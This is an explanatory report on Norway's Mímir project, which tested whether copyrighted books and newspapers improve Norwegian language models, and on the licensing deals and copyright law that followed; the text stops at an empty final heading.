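# The Mímir project and payment for AI training on copyrighted text in Norway

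## Why the government asked whether copyrighted text improves Norwegian language models

In the first half of 2024, the National Library of Norway and two universities ran Mímir, a research project that tested whether copyrighted Norwegian books and newspapers improve language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text). The copyrighted text helped on average, and in December 2025 the library agreed to pay NOK 45 million a year to train on newspapers. It also negotiated an agreement for books, but the government has not funded it.

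The wish for a Norwegian model came before the question about copyright. A model trained mostly on English text tends to reflect English-speaking societies. In *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts* (2025), Svein Arne Brygfjeld asked whether Norway can risk depending entirely on large technology companies in other parts of the world. Brygfjeld is an AI adviser to the National Library, which holds most of the Norwegian text.

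### The library and its texts

The library holds this text because of legal deposit. Stortinget's *Innst. 286 L (2014–2015)*, a parliamentary committee report, describes legal deposit as a statutory duty on publishers, printers, producers and importers to hand over copies of everything they make available to the public. The library keeps the copies as source material for research and documentation. Under the amendments in Stortinget's *Lov om endringar i lov om avleveringsplikt for allment tilgjengelege dokument* (2015), the duty covers both digital and physical documents and can require up to seven copies.

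The library has also spent years scanning, and according to Brygfjeld it has digitised nearly every book published in Norway and large parts of the country's printed newspapers and journals. The National Library of Norway reported in *The Mímir Project* (2024) that it assembled about 18 billion words of in-copyright books and 9 billion words of in-copyright newspapers for Mímir alone.

None of this gives the library the right to train a model on the texts and release it. Deposit law requires publishers to deliver material, and the regulations under the Copyright Act let the library make digital copies for preservation, but copyright stays with the rights holders, such as authors, translators, journalists and publishers. Kopinor, which licenses copying on their behalf, has argued in a consultation on the deposit rules that the law is meant to preserve material for future research and documentation,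 not to provide immediate access to new publications. Brygfjeld, on the library's side, likewise concluded that in most cases nobody can train on recent literature and newspapers without infringing someone's rights. The library already had agreements with some newspapers to use their text for language technology, but these mostly concerned the words and how they fit together rather than the intellectual content.

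A text and data mining exception is a rule in copyright law that allows automated analysis of texts without permission, under set conditions. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two such exceptions, which the National Library (Nasjonalbiblioteket) summarised for the government. One covers scientific research by institutions with lawful access to the material. The other is general but applies only where the rights holder has not expressly forbidden such use.

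### Who the parties are

The Ministry of Culture and Equality (Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet) is responsible for copyright legislation. It also sets the National Library's goals and passes on its budget, about NOK 762 million for operations in 2024. The library held the texts, wanted models trained on them, led the research into their value and later negotiated with the people who wanted payment.

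Most of those people negotiate through Kopinor, an organisation of 23 associations of creators and publishers. It makes agreements on copying and other uses of protected works for Norwegian and foreign rights holders, and collects and distributes the payments. Under Kopinor's by-laws, an association can join only if it is entitled to make such agreements for its own members. Kopinor's *Høringsuttalelse*, a consultation response on a Norwegian AI law, lists AI training rights among those it can manage with authority from its member associations.

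Five of the associations matter most here, and all belong to Kopinor. The Norwegian Media Businesses' Association (Mediebedriftenes Landsforening, MBL) represents newspaper publishers, and the Norwegian Union of Journalists represents the people who write for them. The book publishers in the Norwegian Publishers' Association (Forleggerforeningen) account for roughly 85 percent of publishing turnover in Norway, according to the association's *Ny nasjonal digitaliseringsstrategi* (2023). The Norwegian Authors' Union (Den norske Forfatterforening), founded in 1893, organises writers of fiction for adults and has 750 members by its own count. The Norwegian Non-Fiction Writers' and Translators' Association (NFFO) covers non-fiction, which it defines broadly, from general non-fiction for children and adults to academic writing and school textbooks (NFFO, 2023).

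So publishers and writers bargain with the library as one party and divide the money between them afterwards. They also had working contact with the library outside the negotiations. In 2024, MBL, the journalists, the editors and the specialised press oversaw a joint report on generative AI and copyright, and Brygfjeld wrote its survey of training datasets.

### How an extended collective licence works

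A library could not feasibly find and ask every author, translator and heir with rights in several hundred thousand books. An extended collective licence removes the need to do so. A user signs one agreement with an organisation that represents many of the rights holders, and the law extends the agreement to those it does not represent. According to Kopinor's *Extended collective licence*, the organisation must represent a substantial number of the creators of the relevant type of work and be suited to managing rights in the field. When it distributes the money, it must also treat rights holders it does not represent in the same way as those it does.

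The library's Bookshelf service (Bokhylla) has operated under such a licence for years. The current agreement, Kopinor's *Bokhylla-avtalen* (2024), dates from 13 October 2023 and replaced one from 2012.

The agreement with Kopinor allows the library to show printed books published in Norway up to and including 2005, including translations, to anyone with a Norwegian IP address. Readers see scanned pages on a screen, and the library must not make it easy to download, copy or print them. Users abroad can get access on request, mainly for research and education. The agreement doesn't cover books whose copyright has expired, since nobody needs a licence for them.

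On its own, the agreement binds only the rights holders Kopinor represents, but sections 50 and 63 of the Copyright Act extend it to everyone else with rights in the same kind of material. The Bookshelf can therefore include a local history published in 1987 even if its author never joined an association and was never asked for permission. The author can have the book removed by applying to Kopinor.

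The library pays one annual sum, NOK 24.5 million for 2024, which rises with the consumer price index. Kopinor pays authors and publishers individually where it has good enough data, according to its *Ny Bokhylla-avtale 2024*. The rest goes to the member associations to distribute, and the translators' share depends on how many of the titles are translations. Kopinor's *National library* gives the number of books as 400,000, so the payment is a little over NOK 60 per title per year, or somewhat more if that number includes books out of copyright.

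The library also buys protection from claims. If a rights holder whom Kopinor does not represent demands payment for a use the agreement covers, the library rejects the claim and refers it to Kopinor, which must meet it. For users outside Norway, the library and Kopinor share the risk equally. This protection may be worth as much as the permission itself to an institution that handles hundreds of thousands of works.

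Under the Bookshelf agreement, however, the library may not use the books to build language corpora or train artificial intelligence without a separate agreement, except where copyright regulations already permit it. The two sides signed that clause eight weeks before the ministry commissioned what became Mímir, so they were already treating training as a separate use whose terms they had yet to settle.

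There are good reasons to treat training separately. If the Bookshelf agreement ends, the library has to take the protected books off its open website, and people can no longer read them there. It cannot withdraw a model that others have already downloaded, and under the newspaper agreement that the library and Kopinor wrote in 2025, termination does not affect models already released. The legal basis also differs. The Copyright Act has specific provisions for extended licences in education, workplaces, and libraries and archives, and for audiovisual works, but none for training models. Training therefore falls under section 63, which covers other, more limited agreements. Under that section, Kopinor needs approval from the Norwegian Industrial Property Office before a training licence can cover rightsholders it does not represent. The newspaper agreement, Kopinor's *Agreement on the use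 of copyright-protected material* (2026), includes this condition.

### The demand for payment and the ministry's assignment

Writers had been pressing the ministry since the spring of 2023. On 27 April seven of their associations jointly asked for a meeting on AI and copyright, according to Den norske Forfatterforening's *Leiarbrev august 2023* (2023). They wanted the government to update its 2020 AI strategy and make strong copyright protection central to it. The union also asked members in the newsletter to report at once if they suspected that someone had trained a model on their texts.

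In its report on Mímir, the National Library of Norway traces the project to November, when the country's "right-holders organization", which it does not name, contacted the government and demanded compensation for the use of its material in training generative AI. The government was also collecting views on a new digitalisation strategy at the time, so there is a written record of the associations' arguments from those weeks.

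NFFO made the most concrete proposal. On 30 November it asked the government to earmark NOK 100 million so that research and technology groups could negotiate with authors for the right to train on their works. It based the figure on what the state pays authors for library use of their books, NOK 164.2 million in the 2024 budget, but asked for less because the first period would be a trial open to a limited set of groups. The agreements would be extended collective licences under section 63, and individual authors could withdraw their works. NBU (2023), the association of children's writers, had proposed the same scheme three days earlier, in places word for word, so the two organisations were plainly coordinating.

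NFFO supported building a Norwegian model, on the condition that writers were paid. It argued that the country needed one soon, because otherwise foreign companies would shape how machines understand Norwegian language and culture. Kopinor's *Innspill til nasjonal digitaliseringsstrategi* (2023), also from 30 November, made a similar argument and offered the Bookshelf as the example to follow. Kopinor wrote that unsettled rights were causing great uncertainty among both technology developers and rights holders. A bill to bring the two text and data mining exceptions into Norwegian law had just gone out for comment, and the authors' associations were already worried that it would weaken their position.

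The ministry wrote to the National Library on 8 December 2023, asking it to start a coordinated research project on "the value of copyright-protected material in the training of Norwegian generative language models" and to bring in relevant Norwegian research groups. Authors' and publishers' organisations were to be invited to follow the work. The library was then to use the results to consider the grounds for a possible compensation scheme for Norwegian rights holders, and possibly draft one. *The project “MIMIR” on copyrighted content* (2024), from NorwAI, an AI research centre at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), reproduces the assignment in English.

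The ministry's explanation for the assignment differs slightly from the library's. The ministry cited its dialogue with the library and issues the library had raised about training on protected material, but did not mention a demand from rights holders. Both accounts are probably true. The library wanted to know what it could use, the rights holders wanted to be paid, and an estimate of how much the texts improved a model would help with both.

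The ministry also promised very little, writing only of a "possible" scheme. Nasjonalbiblioteket's *Mímir-prosjektet* (2024), the Norwegian version of the library's report, likewise describes both the negotiations and the scheme as only possible. The English version omits this qualification and states that the evidence "will inform the formulation of a compensation scheme". Someone who read only the English version could easily think the government had already decided to pay.

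*Statsbudsjettet 2024* (Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet, 2024), the ministry's allocation letter to the library of 17 January 2024, referred to the December assignment and noted an increase of NOK 3 million for work on Norwegian language technology. The increase was partly meant to help Norwegian models develop within the limits of copyright law and agreements. NFFO had asked for more than thirty times as much, but for a different purpose, since the NOK 3 million was for the library's work, not for authors.

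The library met NorwAI on 20 December, and on 5 January 2024 the two agreed with the Language Technology Group at the University of Oslo to run a joint project until the summer. They left the compensation scheme out of the project. The library would prepare one training dataset with copyrighted content and one without, and the two university groups would decide which models to train and how to test them.

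This kept the people who designed the tests at some distance from the question of payment, but not completely separate from it. Brygfjeld says that rights holders from both the newspaper and the book side followed the project through meetings and could "to some extent influence the process". Brygfjeld considers this useful preparation for the negotiations, and it may well have been. But it also gave organisations with a financial interest in a particular result some influence while the research was still under way.

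## What Mímir measured and what it says about the value of protected text

The Mímir project was meant to compare language models that differed only in their training text. The experiment did not fully match that design, and some of the discrepancies affect what can be concluded about payment.

### Two training corpora

The library built two training corpora. The smaller, *base*, has 40 billion words from sources such as Wikipedia and crawls of the open web. The larger, *extended*, adds the in-copyright books and newspapers in the library's digital collection, for a total of 82 billion words. The library cleaned both, removed duplicates and balanced the languages so that other languages would not outweigh Norwegian.

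*Base* contains some protected text. The National Library of Norway writes in its English report that *Base* contains nothing protected by Norwegian copyright, but in the Norwegian version it writes only that this is mainly so. Some of the protected text probably comes from newspapers that had already let the library use their text for language technology. A web crawl also picks up a lot of copyrighted writing. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2025), the conference paper on the project, describes the tested text more exactly as "publisher-controlled". Mímir therefore compared models trained with and without the contents of published books and newspapers, which is narrower than comparing protected text with unprotected text.

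*Extended* is 42 billion words larger than *base*, but the in-copyright books and newspapers together come to about 26 billion. The library's report does not explain the remaining 16 billion.

### Seventeen models

The team trained 17 models, each with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). That was small even in 2024. GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, has 25 times as many. All the models used the design of Mistral 7B, a freely available model from the French company Mistral, and training them took about 270,000 hours of processor time in total.

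The main comparison used four core models. The team trained two from scratch, one on *base* and one on *extended*. It made the other two by continuing to train Mistral 7B, which had already been trained on other text, again one on *base* and one on *extended*. This method, called a warm start, is much closer to what a developer with a limited budget would do.

All four core models were trained on the same amount of text, roughly 160 billion words (64,000 steps of about 2.5 million words each). That is about four passes through *base* but only about two through *extended*, so the *extended* models were trained on twice as much distinct text. Some of their advantage may come from this variety rather than from the protected text. Training on a third corpus, as large as *extended* but made only of open text, would have separated the two effects, but the team did not do this.

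To see which kinds of protected text mattered, the team took the from-scratch *base* model and trained nine copies of it for another 10,000 steps, each on a different selection of in-copyright text. The selections were:

- all books, newspapers, and the two together
- fiction alone, non-fiction alone, and non-fiction with newspapers
- books originally written in Norwegian, the same books with newspapers, and translated books

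The last four of the 17 were versions of the core models that the team trained further on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses to make them better at following requests. This raised the scores of all four by similar amounts, so any advantage one model had over another came from pre-training, the first and general stage of training.

### How the team scored them

Few tests for Norwegian existed when the project began, so the team put together its own set of 28 tasks. It grouped them into nine skills: sentiment analysis (judging the emotional tone of a text), fairness and truthfulness, reading comprehension, world knowledge, commonsense reasoning, Norwegian grammar and usage, summarisation, translation, and the variety and readability of a model's output.

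For each task, the team tried several prompts containing 0, 1, 4 or 16 solved examples and kept the model's best result. It then combined the results into one overall score. The library cautions that this mixes different kinds of measures. A point gained in translation cancels out a point lost in punctuation, though few users would consider them equivalent.

### What the scores show

The model trained from scratch with the protected text scored 6.73 percent higher overall than the one trained from scratch without it. It also ranked ahead on all nine skills. That result is more persuasive than the overall score because it doesn't depend on how the team weighted the tasks.

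For the two models started from Mistral 7B, most of this advantage disappears. The model with protected text ranked ahead on four skills, behind on three, and tied on two. The library calls the difference very small and says further tests are needed to know whether it is statistically significant. It is also unclear which model did better on some skills, because the library writes that the *base* version has better Norwegian and the *extended* version has better fairness and truthfulness, but its ranking table shows the reverse.

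In the same ranking, a model built on Mistral 7B without the library's protected collection placed ahead of a model trained from scratch with it on six of nine skills. The from-scratch model placed higher on Norwegian grammar and usage, summarisation, and variety and readability. A developer who cared only about the average would therefore have done better to start from a free foreign model than to license Norwegian books and newspapers and train a model from scratch.

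Nobody outside Mistral knows what text Mistral 7B was trained on. It may have included Norwegian books and newspapers, in which case the model supposedly built without protected text had benefited from some of it anyway. Nasjonalbiblioteket is therefore less certain of its conclusions about the warm-started models. It also found that starting from a model trained mostly on English worsened results on some tasks.

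The scores for the separate kinds of text, again as a change from the from-scratch *base* model, were as follows.

| Text added to *base* | Words (billions) | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.37% |
| Original Norwegian books and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.51% |
| Non-fiction books | 12.4 | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | 5.3 | −1.40% |

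Newspapers did most of the work, with fewer words than non-fiction. Fiction was the only addition of the nine that lowered the score.

These gains are probably slightly overstated. Each of these models trained for 10,000 more steps than the *base* model, and the team did not run a control that gave *base* the same extra steps on its own corpus. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra training. By the same reasoning, the fiction model did slightly worse than the table indicates, since its score fell despite the extra steps.

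If the *base* model's score is set at 100, adding newspapers raises it to 106.37 and adding non-fiction books raises it to 103.22. If the two gains were independent, adding both would give 109.59, but the actual result was 106.52. Non-fiction therefore adds 3.22 points without newspapers and only 0.15 points with them, a difference small enough to be chance, since the team trained each model only once. Newspapers add 6.37 points without non-fiction and 3.30 with it. The combined gain is smaller than the sum partly because the combined model had the same number of training steps as the others and so spent less time on each kind of text. A model also presumably learns many of the same things from both kinds.

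### From a better score to a sum of money

Mímir's results are not enough to set a price for protected text. Converting the 6.73 percent gain in test results into kroner would require knowing what a better model is worth to its users and what it would cost to get the same improvement another way. Mímir measured neither, though the results for the warm-started models suggest that the cost of the alternative could be quite low.

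The experiment also cannot rank individual works. The average book in the collection has about 37,000 words, in a training run of 160 billion. Measuring one book's contribution would require training one model with it and one without, at an average of about 16,000 processor hours each, and the difference would be far smaller than the ordinary variation between two runs. Mímir measured the average effect of several hundred thousand books at once, and its non-fiction category does not separate a careful work of history from a hastily assembled manual.

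Dividing money between groups looks more feasible, since the team did measure groups, but the shares would depend on the rule used. Suppose newspapers and non-fiction writers had to share a payment. If they shared it by number of words, non-fiction would get 58 percent. If they shared it by contribution to the score, the result would depend on whose text was counted first. The Shapley value, a standard method in economics, deals with this by averaging over every possible order, and here it would give non-fiction 26 percent. Both rules are defensible, and the data can't be used to determine which is right.

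Kopinor already divides money between the same groups without any such test. It split about NOK 54 million for digital copying of Norwegian material in schools in 2025 by type of content and by organisation (Kopinor, 2026). The association of non-fiction writers and translators received NOK 9.8 million for teaching material and NOK 4.3 million for non-fiction. A similar split for AI training would not need benchmark scores, but it would need an agreed way of counting whose texts the library had used.

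De la Rosa and colleagues write that their experiments "could inform" a compensation scheme and that books and newspapers "tend to" improve performance, but they did not claim to have found a price. The library's stated aim was to identify where protected material makes a substantial difference. Kungl. biblioteket, Sweden's national library, looked at the Norwegian case in a 2026 report on its own language models. It observes that analysing compensation models was not originally a stated purpose of Mímir, but that the project later had considerable consequences for policy. One was that the Norwegian library got a mandate to negotiate with rights holders.

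### How the library and Kopinor use the result

In those negotiations, the library and Kopinor stated the finding more firmly. The preamble to Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) says Mímir "established the substantial value" of protected texts as training data, and the two parties present this as the basis for their terms. Others have summarised the project similarly. Sigma2's *Mímir* (2025), from the state company that provided computing power, reports "significant performance improvements", particularly where facts and rich language matter, but omits the fiction result and the warm start. *Mímir project and training on copyright-protected material*, from the Norwegian Directorate of Health (Helsedirektoratet), says simply that models trained on protected Norwegian text achieve better quality.

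That summary is fair for models trained from scratch. But the agreement also lets the library build on models that others have already trained, where Mímir found the least benefit from protected text. Building on existing models is common practice. Kungl. biblioteket does this because large international models already contain linguistic knowledge that would be very expensive for a small country to reproduce.

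Sweden's experience also suggests that Mímir's warm-start results may understate what a national collection can add. Kungl. biblioteket trained a Swedish speech recognition model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings with transcripts, and its largest version made half as many word errors as a comparable international model. Because the material was speech, about 40 percent of it from parliamentary debates, this is weak evidence about novels and newspapers. But it shows that local data can make a large difference when the international model has had too little of it. Kungl. biblioteket now considers training data, rather than expertise or computing power, the remaining bottleneck for competitive Swedish models.

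Mímir's numbers are becoming dated. Developers in 2026 can start from models far stronger than Mistral 7B. These models might gain less from Norwegian books and newspapers because they are already better at Norwegian, or they might gain more because they make better use of the text. We can't tell which from an experiment on 7-billion-parameter models from 2024, and the library lists model size and design among the questions it left open.

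### The trouble with fiction

In Mímir, training on fiction made the model worse, which is the project's hardest result for rights holders to use. If payment were based on measured benefit, novelists would have a weaker claim than journalists or non-fiction writers. Read literally, the result would give novelists no claim to payment.

The drop was uneven across the nine skills. The model with added fiction produced more varied text than the others but did worse than all of them at grammar and punctuation. The team called this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian Nobel laureate who has written long novels almost without full stops. A model that learns this style will score lower on a punctuation test, but it is doubtful whether that makes it a worse model of Norwegian.

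The team's method also put fiction at a disadvantage. To give every selection the same amount of training, it repeated the smaller ones, so the model went through the fiction more than five times but the newspapers only about twice. This much repetition can make a model fit too closely to one kind of text and lose some of what it had learned before. The National Library of Norway concedes that a design with less repetition might have shown a different trend. A better test would remove the fiction from the whole *extended* corpus and train again from scratch, but the library estimates that comparing the two methods would have taken about five times the computing power. The team found that a long final stage of training on only fiction lowers the average score, but it did not test whether a model trained on everything else would be better without novels. The from-scratch *extended* model, whose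 corpus included the fiction, had the highest overall score in that comparison.

The library writes that it still lacks proper ways to assess creative writing in Norwegian, which often requires human judges, and that its test tasks may therefore lean towards commercial and routine uses. Most of the 28 tasks measure whether a model gets something right. Almost none could measure how well it writes dialogue or narrative, where one would first look for the influence of novels.

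Given these objections, the −1.40 percent figure does not justify setting a novelist's share at zero. But the objections don't show that fiction helps, and in March 2025 de la Rosa and colleagues still reported that fiction "seems to be detrimental".

Writers also argue that payment is owed for use, regardless of the scores. They were making this argument before Mímir began. In August 2023 Den norske Forfatterforening shared with its members a statement by Morten Visby, leader of the Danish authors' association, who called AI training a mass exploitation of literary rights, without permission or payment. In *Tre prinsipper for KI* (2025), Kopinor and its five Nordic counterparts ask AI developers for openness, permission and fair compensation, demands that apply equally to a novel and a news report. Kopinor gives another reason for payment in its *Høringsuttalelse ny lov om kunstig intelligens*,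 explaining that the money it collects goes back to rights holders so that they can create new works.

The Bookshelf agreement is a precedent, since under it the library pays to show books online regardless of whether a particular book benefits its readers. The library has adopted similar language about training. In Nasjonalbiblioteket's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026), the acting National Librarian, Trond Myklebust, says the newspaper agreement compensates rights holders for the library's use.

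The argument from use protects novelists but weakens the case for paying rights holders as a group. If benefit doesn't matter, the 6.73 percent isn't a reason to pay, just as the −1.40 percent isn't a reason to refuse. Kopinor can avoid the contradiction by citing the scores only to explain why the state should want the texts, and deciding who gets paid by whose texts are used. The newspaper agreement takes roughly this approach. Its preamble cites Mímir, but its payment clause sets a single annual sum for the use of the material, regardless of how well the resulting models perform.

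## What each party wanted, and whether payment is legally required

The library and Kopinor agreed that Norway should have its own language models. The library needed a deal that let it lawfully use text in models it gives away. Authors, book publishers and newspapers wanted the state to accept that training requires permission and payment. Newspapers also wanted protection against models that compete with them for readers.

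When the library signed the newspaper agreement in December 2025, the law was fairly clear about whether it had to pay. That will become much less clear once Norway adopts the EU's 2019 copyright directive.

### The library and the government

The library could already train on protected text for research. Regulations under the Copyright Act let it copy works in its collections, including deposited ones, to build language corpora without applying to the ministry first. In the 2024 report written with Gander and Liu for the media organisations, Brygfjeld explained that this permission covers only research and concerns the structure of the language rather than the intellectual content. The library may not pass such a corpus to a company for development work, or to a public body that isn't a research institution.

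Text that anyone may use freely is a poor substitute for copyrighted text. Of the about 14.4 billion words from books in the library's corpus at the time, only 1.9 billion were out of copyright. Brygfjeld warned that old books push a model towards the written Norwegian of the early twentieth century.

The library therefore had good reason to want an agreement. It could not hand out the books, but it could train models on them itself and release the models, so that companies and public agencies would benefit from the collection without receiving the texts. Releasing the models for general use went beyond research, so the library needed the rights holders' consent.

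The government wanted a national AI infrastructure by 2030, including models trained on Norwegian and Sámi content. The digitalisation ministry commissioned a survey of the field from Agenda Kaupang. The survey, *Fra ord til økosystem* (2025), identifies the shortage of open and rights-cleared data as a persistent obstacle and recommends public money to make such data available. That autumn, culture minister Lubna Jaffery defended the spending as important for Norwegian language and culture.

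The survey also gives reasons for doubt. Nearly all the language models used in Norway are foreign, and Norwegian ones seem to have few practical users, apart from the library's speech recognition model. Agenda Kaupang wanted the state to focus on getting organisations to use AI. It also suggested that KI Norge, a new state body for AI, could assess the economics of buying content rights. The library signed the newspaper agreement less than three months later.

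### Authors and book publishers

While Mímir was still running, Kopinor set out its legal position in *Forslag til endringer av åndsverkloven 2024* (2024), a response to the ministry's draft bill on the directive. It argued that generative AI made clear limits on the text and data mining exceptions essential. Kopinor later added a historical argument in its response on the AI law. The directive does not mention AI or machine learning as examples of mining, and countries had already written its rules into national law when generative AI broke through in 2022. On this view, legislators gave researchers and companies the right to look for patterns in text without considering generative AI.

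This is a better argument for changing the law than for reading it narrowly. The directive defines mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text to generate information, a definition that isn't limited to the technology of 2019. The EU's later AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to respect reservations made under the directive, which would make little sense if the mining exception didn't apply to training.

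The book side has since added an argument about quality. In Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), the heads of Kopinor, the Norwegian Publishers' Association and NFFO write that books contain long connected texts, complex reasoning and specialist knowledge, and that they complement newspapers rather than replace them. Mímir's scores offer little support for the argument, but its tests were poorly suited to judging literary qualities, so the argument is plausible but largely untested.

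### Newspapers and journalists

Newspapers had asked for protection against competition long before ChatGPT. The library's 2018 agreement with VG, a national daily, let the library use the newspaper's text to develop language technology, but only in ways that did not conflict with services offering VG's historical archive. With generative models, the worry spread from the archive to current news, because someone who asks a chatbot what happened yesterday may never open a newspaper.

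The 2024 media report examined this threat in two ways. Peng Liu, a researcher at NTNU, studied how much of the organisations' content was in the datasets behind OpenAI's models and whether the models could reproduce it. Frank Gander outlined scenarios in which new competitors take over news distribution while publishers use AI only to do their existing work faster. Gander admitted leaning towards pessimism to start a discussion. MBL took a similar line in *Mediene må rustes i møtet med tek-gigantene* (2026), writing that global technology companies increasingly build their services on content from Norwegian media.

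Copyright gives newspapers only part of the protection they want, because it covers how an article is written and not the facts in it. This distinction is central to a case about Google's Gemini chatbot, on which Advocate General Szpunar advised the EU's Court of Justice in November 2026. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026), Szpunar thinks a chatbot makes an article available to the public if the article's wording is systematically recognisable in the chatbot's answers and readers no longer need the original. A chatbot that retells the same facts in different words could stay within the law.

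A contract can restrict more than copyright law does. Kopinor's licence document, *Trening av norske språkmodeller* (2026), excludes specialised models that can deliver media and news services, whether or not they copy anyone's wording.

In *Representantforslag 249 S (2025-2026) om et styrket vern av opphavsrett* (2026), the journalists' union, Norsk Journalistlag, also backed a parliamentary proposal to strengthen copyright against AI. The union has about 8,600 members, including freelancers, and their interests are not identical to the publishers'. A University of Amsterdam paper, described in Rijo's *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (2026), makes the general point that licensing pays rights holders, who are not necessarily the authors. The government's bill would help individual authors somewhat by letting them demand more money if their agreed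 payment turned out to be disproportionately low compared with what the buyer earned, and by requiring buyers to provide information about the use.

### Ways of paying

Like the library, Kopinor and the media organisations studied AI and copyright. In 2024 Kopinor ran an AI project called Kick and funded the media organisations' report, which the organisations adapted to fit alongside Kick. The negotiations that followed Mímir produced an extended collective licence.

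An extended collective licence covers and pays authors even if they take no action. Its weakness is in how the price is set. *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning* (Axhamn, 2025) examines the challenges under competition law. The obvious concern is that rights holders who might otherwise compete sell through one organisation. Norway also had only one buyer, which was spending public money, so the parties had no market price to compare with.

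Under a rule of individual consent, authors who do nothing stay out. The journalists supported *Representantforslag 249 S*, a proposal in Stortinget that the government require consent for all training on protected material. An expert group for the Danish Ministry of Culture wants the EU to adopt the same rule. This option suits people who object to AI training at any price. Benjamin Harbakk of the artists' campaign group KIKI has warned that artists may stop sharing their work (Håbrekke 2026, *Mener EU vil gjøre tyveri lovlig*). But the library cannot trace every rights holder, so a strict consent rule would leave much of the collection unused and the rights holders of those works unpaid. NFFO's 2023 plan was a compromise that included everyone and let individual authors withdraw.

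Developers and publishers can make direct deals without a new law, as the media group Schibsted has done with OpenAI. But these deals do little for poets or local newspapers. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), by the digital policy think tank Open Future, argues that such deals happen mainly between the largest developers and the largest rights holders.

Open Future proposes a collective payment mechanism tied to training, following a call from the French company Mistral for a European content levy. A levy is a charge that the law imposes on developers whether or not anyone has given permission. Unlike a licence for the National Library, it could cover foreign companies that never sign an agreement with Kopinor. But authors would lose the right to refuse. A levy would change little for the library, because the state would still pay.

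### What the directive allows

The directive's two exceptions differ in who may use them and in whether a rights holder can say no. Neither requires payment.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, including libraries | Anyone |
| Purpose | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose |
| Condition | Lawful access to the work | Lawful access to the work |
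| Can the rights holder prevent it? | No, not even by contract | Yes, by expressly reserving the right |

A rights holder has to make an Article 4 reservation in an appropriate manner, which for online content means a machine-readable form. Kopinor's *Copyright notice* recommends both a robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors to a website what they may collect, and a written notice in the publication that forbids AI training and refers to Article 4. Kopinor points out that the website owner has to specify which crawlers or AI services the robots.txt file applies to, so the file offers little protection against any the owner hasn't heard of.

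A reservation can also fail in court. In a German case described in Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training*, the claimant could not show that a reservation had met the required standard in 2021. The music rights society TONO concludes in its *Input to the bill on amendments to the Intellectual Property Act* (2026) that a broad exception with an opt-out does not work.

A robots.txt file doesn't apply to a book that the library scanned from its own shelves, and a novel from 1987 contains no notice about data mining. Its author would have to object in some other way, and few authors will know that they need to.

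### Where Norway stands

The directive became part of the EEA Agreement, which extends much of EU law to Norway, on 8 December 2023, which happened to be the day the ministry commissioned Mímir. Norway still had to change its own law, and the government did not present its bill, Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet's *Endringer i åndsverkloven mv* (2026), until 27 March 2026. A new section 50 e would implement Article 4, and section 50 f would implement Article 3. The bill would also limit extended collective licences to cases where clearing rights individually is burdensome or impractical, and let any rights holder refuse to take part. Clearing rights for several hundred thousand books should easily meet that test. Newspapers are a less obvious case because many belong to a few large groups, though freelancers and old articles make their rights harder to clear too.

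Creo, a union for artists and musicians, asked the Storting to delay the mining exceptions. In its *Notat til Stortingets familie- og kulturkomité* (2026), Creo argued that the government should wait for the EU's review of the directive and then make fuller use of its freedom to protect rights holders. The proposal did not win a majority. Bente Estil, who chairs the Storting's culture committee, told Håbrekke that Norway could not postpone two articles without postponing the whole directive. On 17 November 2026, the directive's rules were still not in force in Norway.

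So the library could not rely on either exception when it signed with Kopinor in December 2025. For uses beyond its research permission, it needed the consent of the rights holders, who could ask for payment because they were free to refuse. In that sense, the law did require payment for openly released models trained on protected newspapers.

### Whether training counts as mining

Once the exceptions apply in Norway, the answer will depend on whether they cover training generative models. Courts have mostly avoided this question. The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled only on the preparations for training. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. That ruling depended on the model's memorisation of the lyrics, which goes beyond text and data mining, so it is less relevant to models that don't memorise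 their texts.

The Gemini case could have settled the matter for the EU, but Advocate General Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. The opinion discusses those questions anyway, and its reasoning favours developers. The headings in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) state that training involves copying, but that applying the mining exception to it causes "no unreasonable prejudice to the rightholders". The opinion doesn't bind the court, and two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are pending there.

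### Selling permission for what may be free

If the exceptions cover training, collecting societies may be charging for something users can do without permission. In September 2026, Viveca Still, an adviser at Finland's Ministry of Finance, asked in *Licensing works for AI* whether Nordic societies may extend their licences to uses that an exception already covers. An EU directive on collective rights management requires these societies to negotiate in good faith, and a society that sells a permission nobody needs might not be doing so. The paper is about whether the societies' practices comply with existing law, not whether that law is good.

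Still accepts that the scope of the exceptions is uncertain for generative AI. However, a developer clearly needs permission to include protected content in a model's output, and does not need it for uses that an exception plainly covers.

Once rights holders reserve their rights under Article 4, the exception no longer applies and there is something to license. Denmark has already approved a licence on roughly this basis. In *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*, Foged (2026) explains that rights holders who have opted out can still license their works, individually or collectively. The Danish licence presumably covers those works together with uses that fall outside the exception. While the law is unsettled, a licence also spares the user the risk of a lawsuit. In its *Submission to the European Commission* (2026), Kopiosto, Kopinor's Finnish counterpart,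 presents collective licensing as a lawful and efficient way to use large numbers of works.

The answer is weaker for Article 3, because rights holders can't reserve their rights against research. If the National Library trains a model purely for research, a fee for the training copies would buy it only certainty. The same applies under Article 4 to books whose rights holders have never reserved their rights. Still's question has limited force against the December 2025 agreement, because the parties signed it before Norway had the exceptions. It would matter more for a renewal, or for a books agreement signed after the law changes. The bill would also let a renamed Copyright Board hear disputes about licence terms, so a user who thought Kopinor was charging for uses the law allows for free could start there instead of in court.

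### Norwegian novels in Books3

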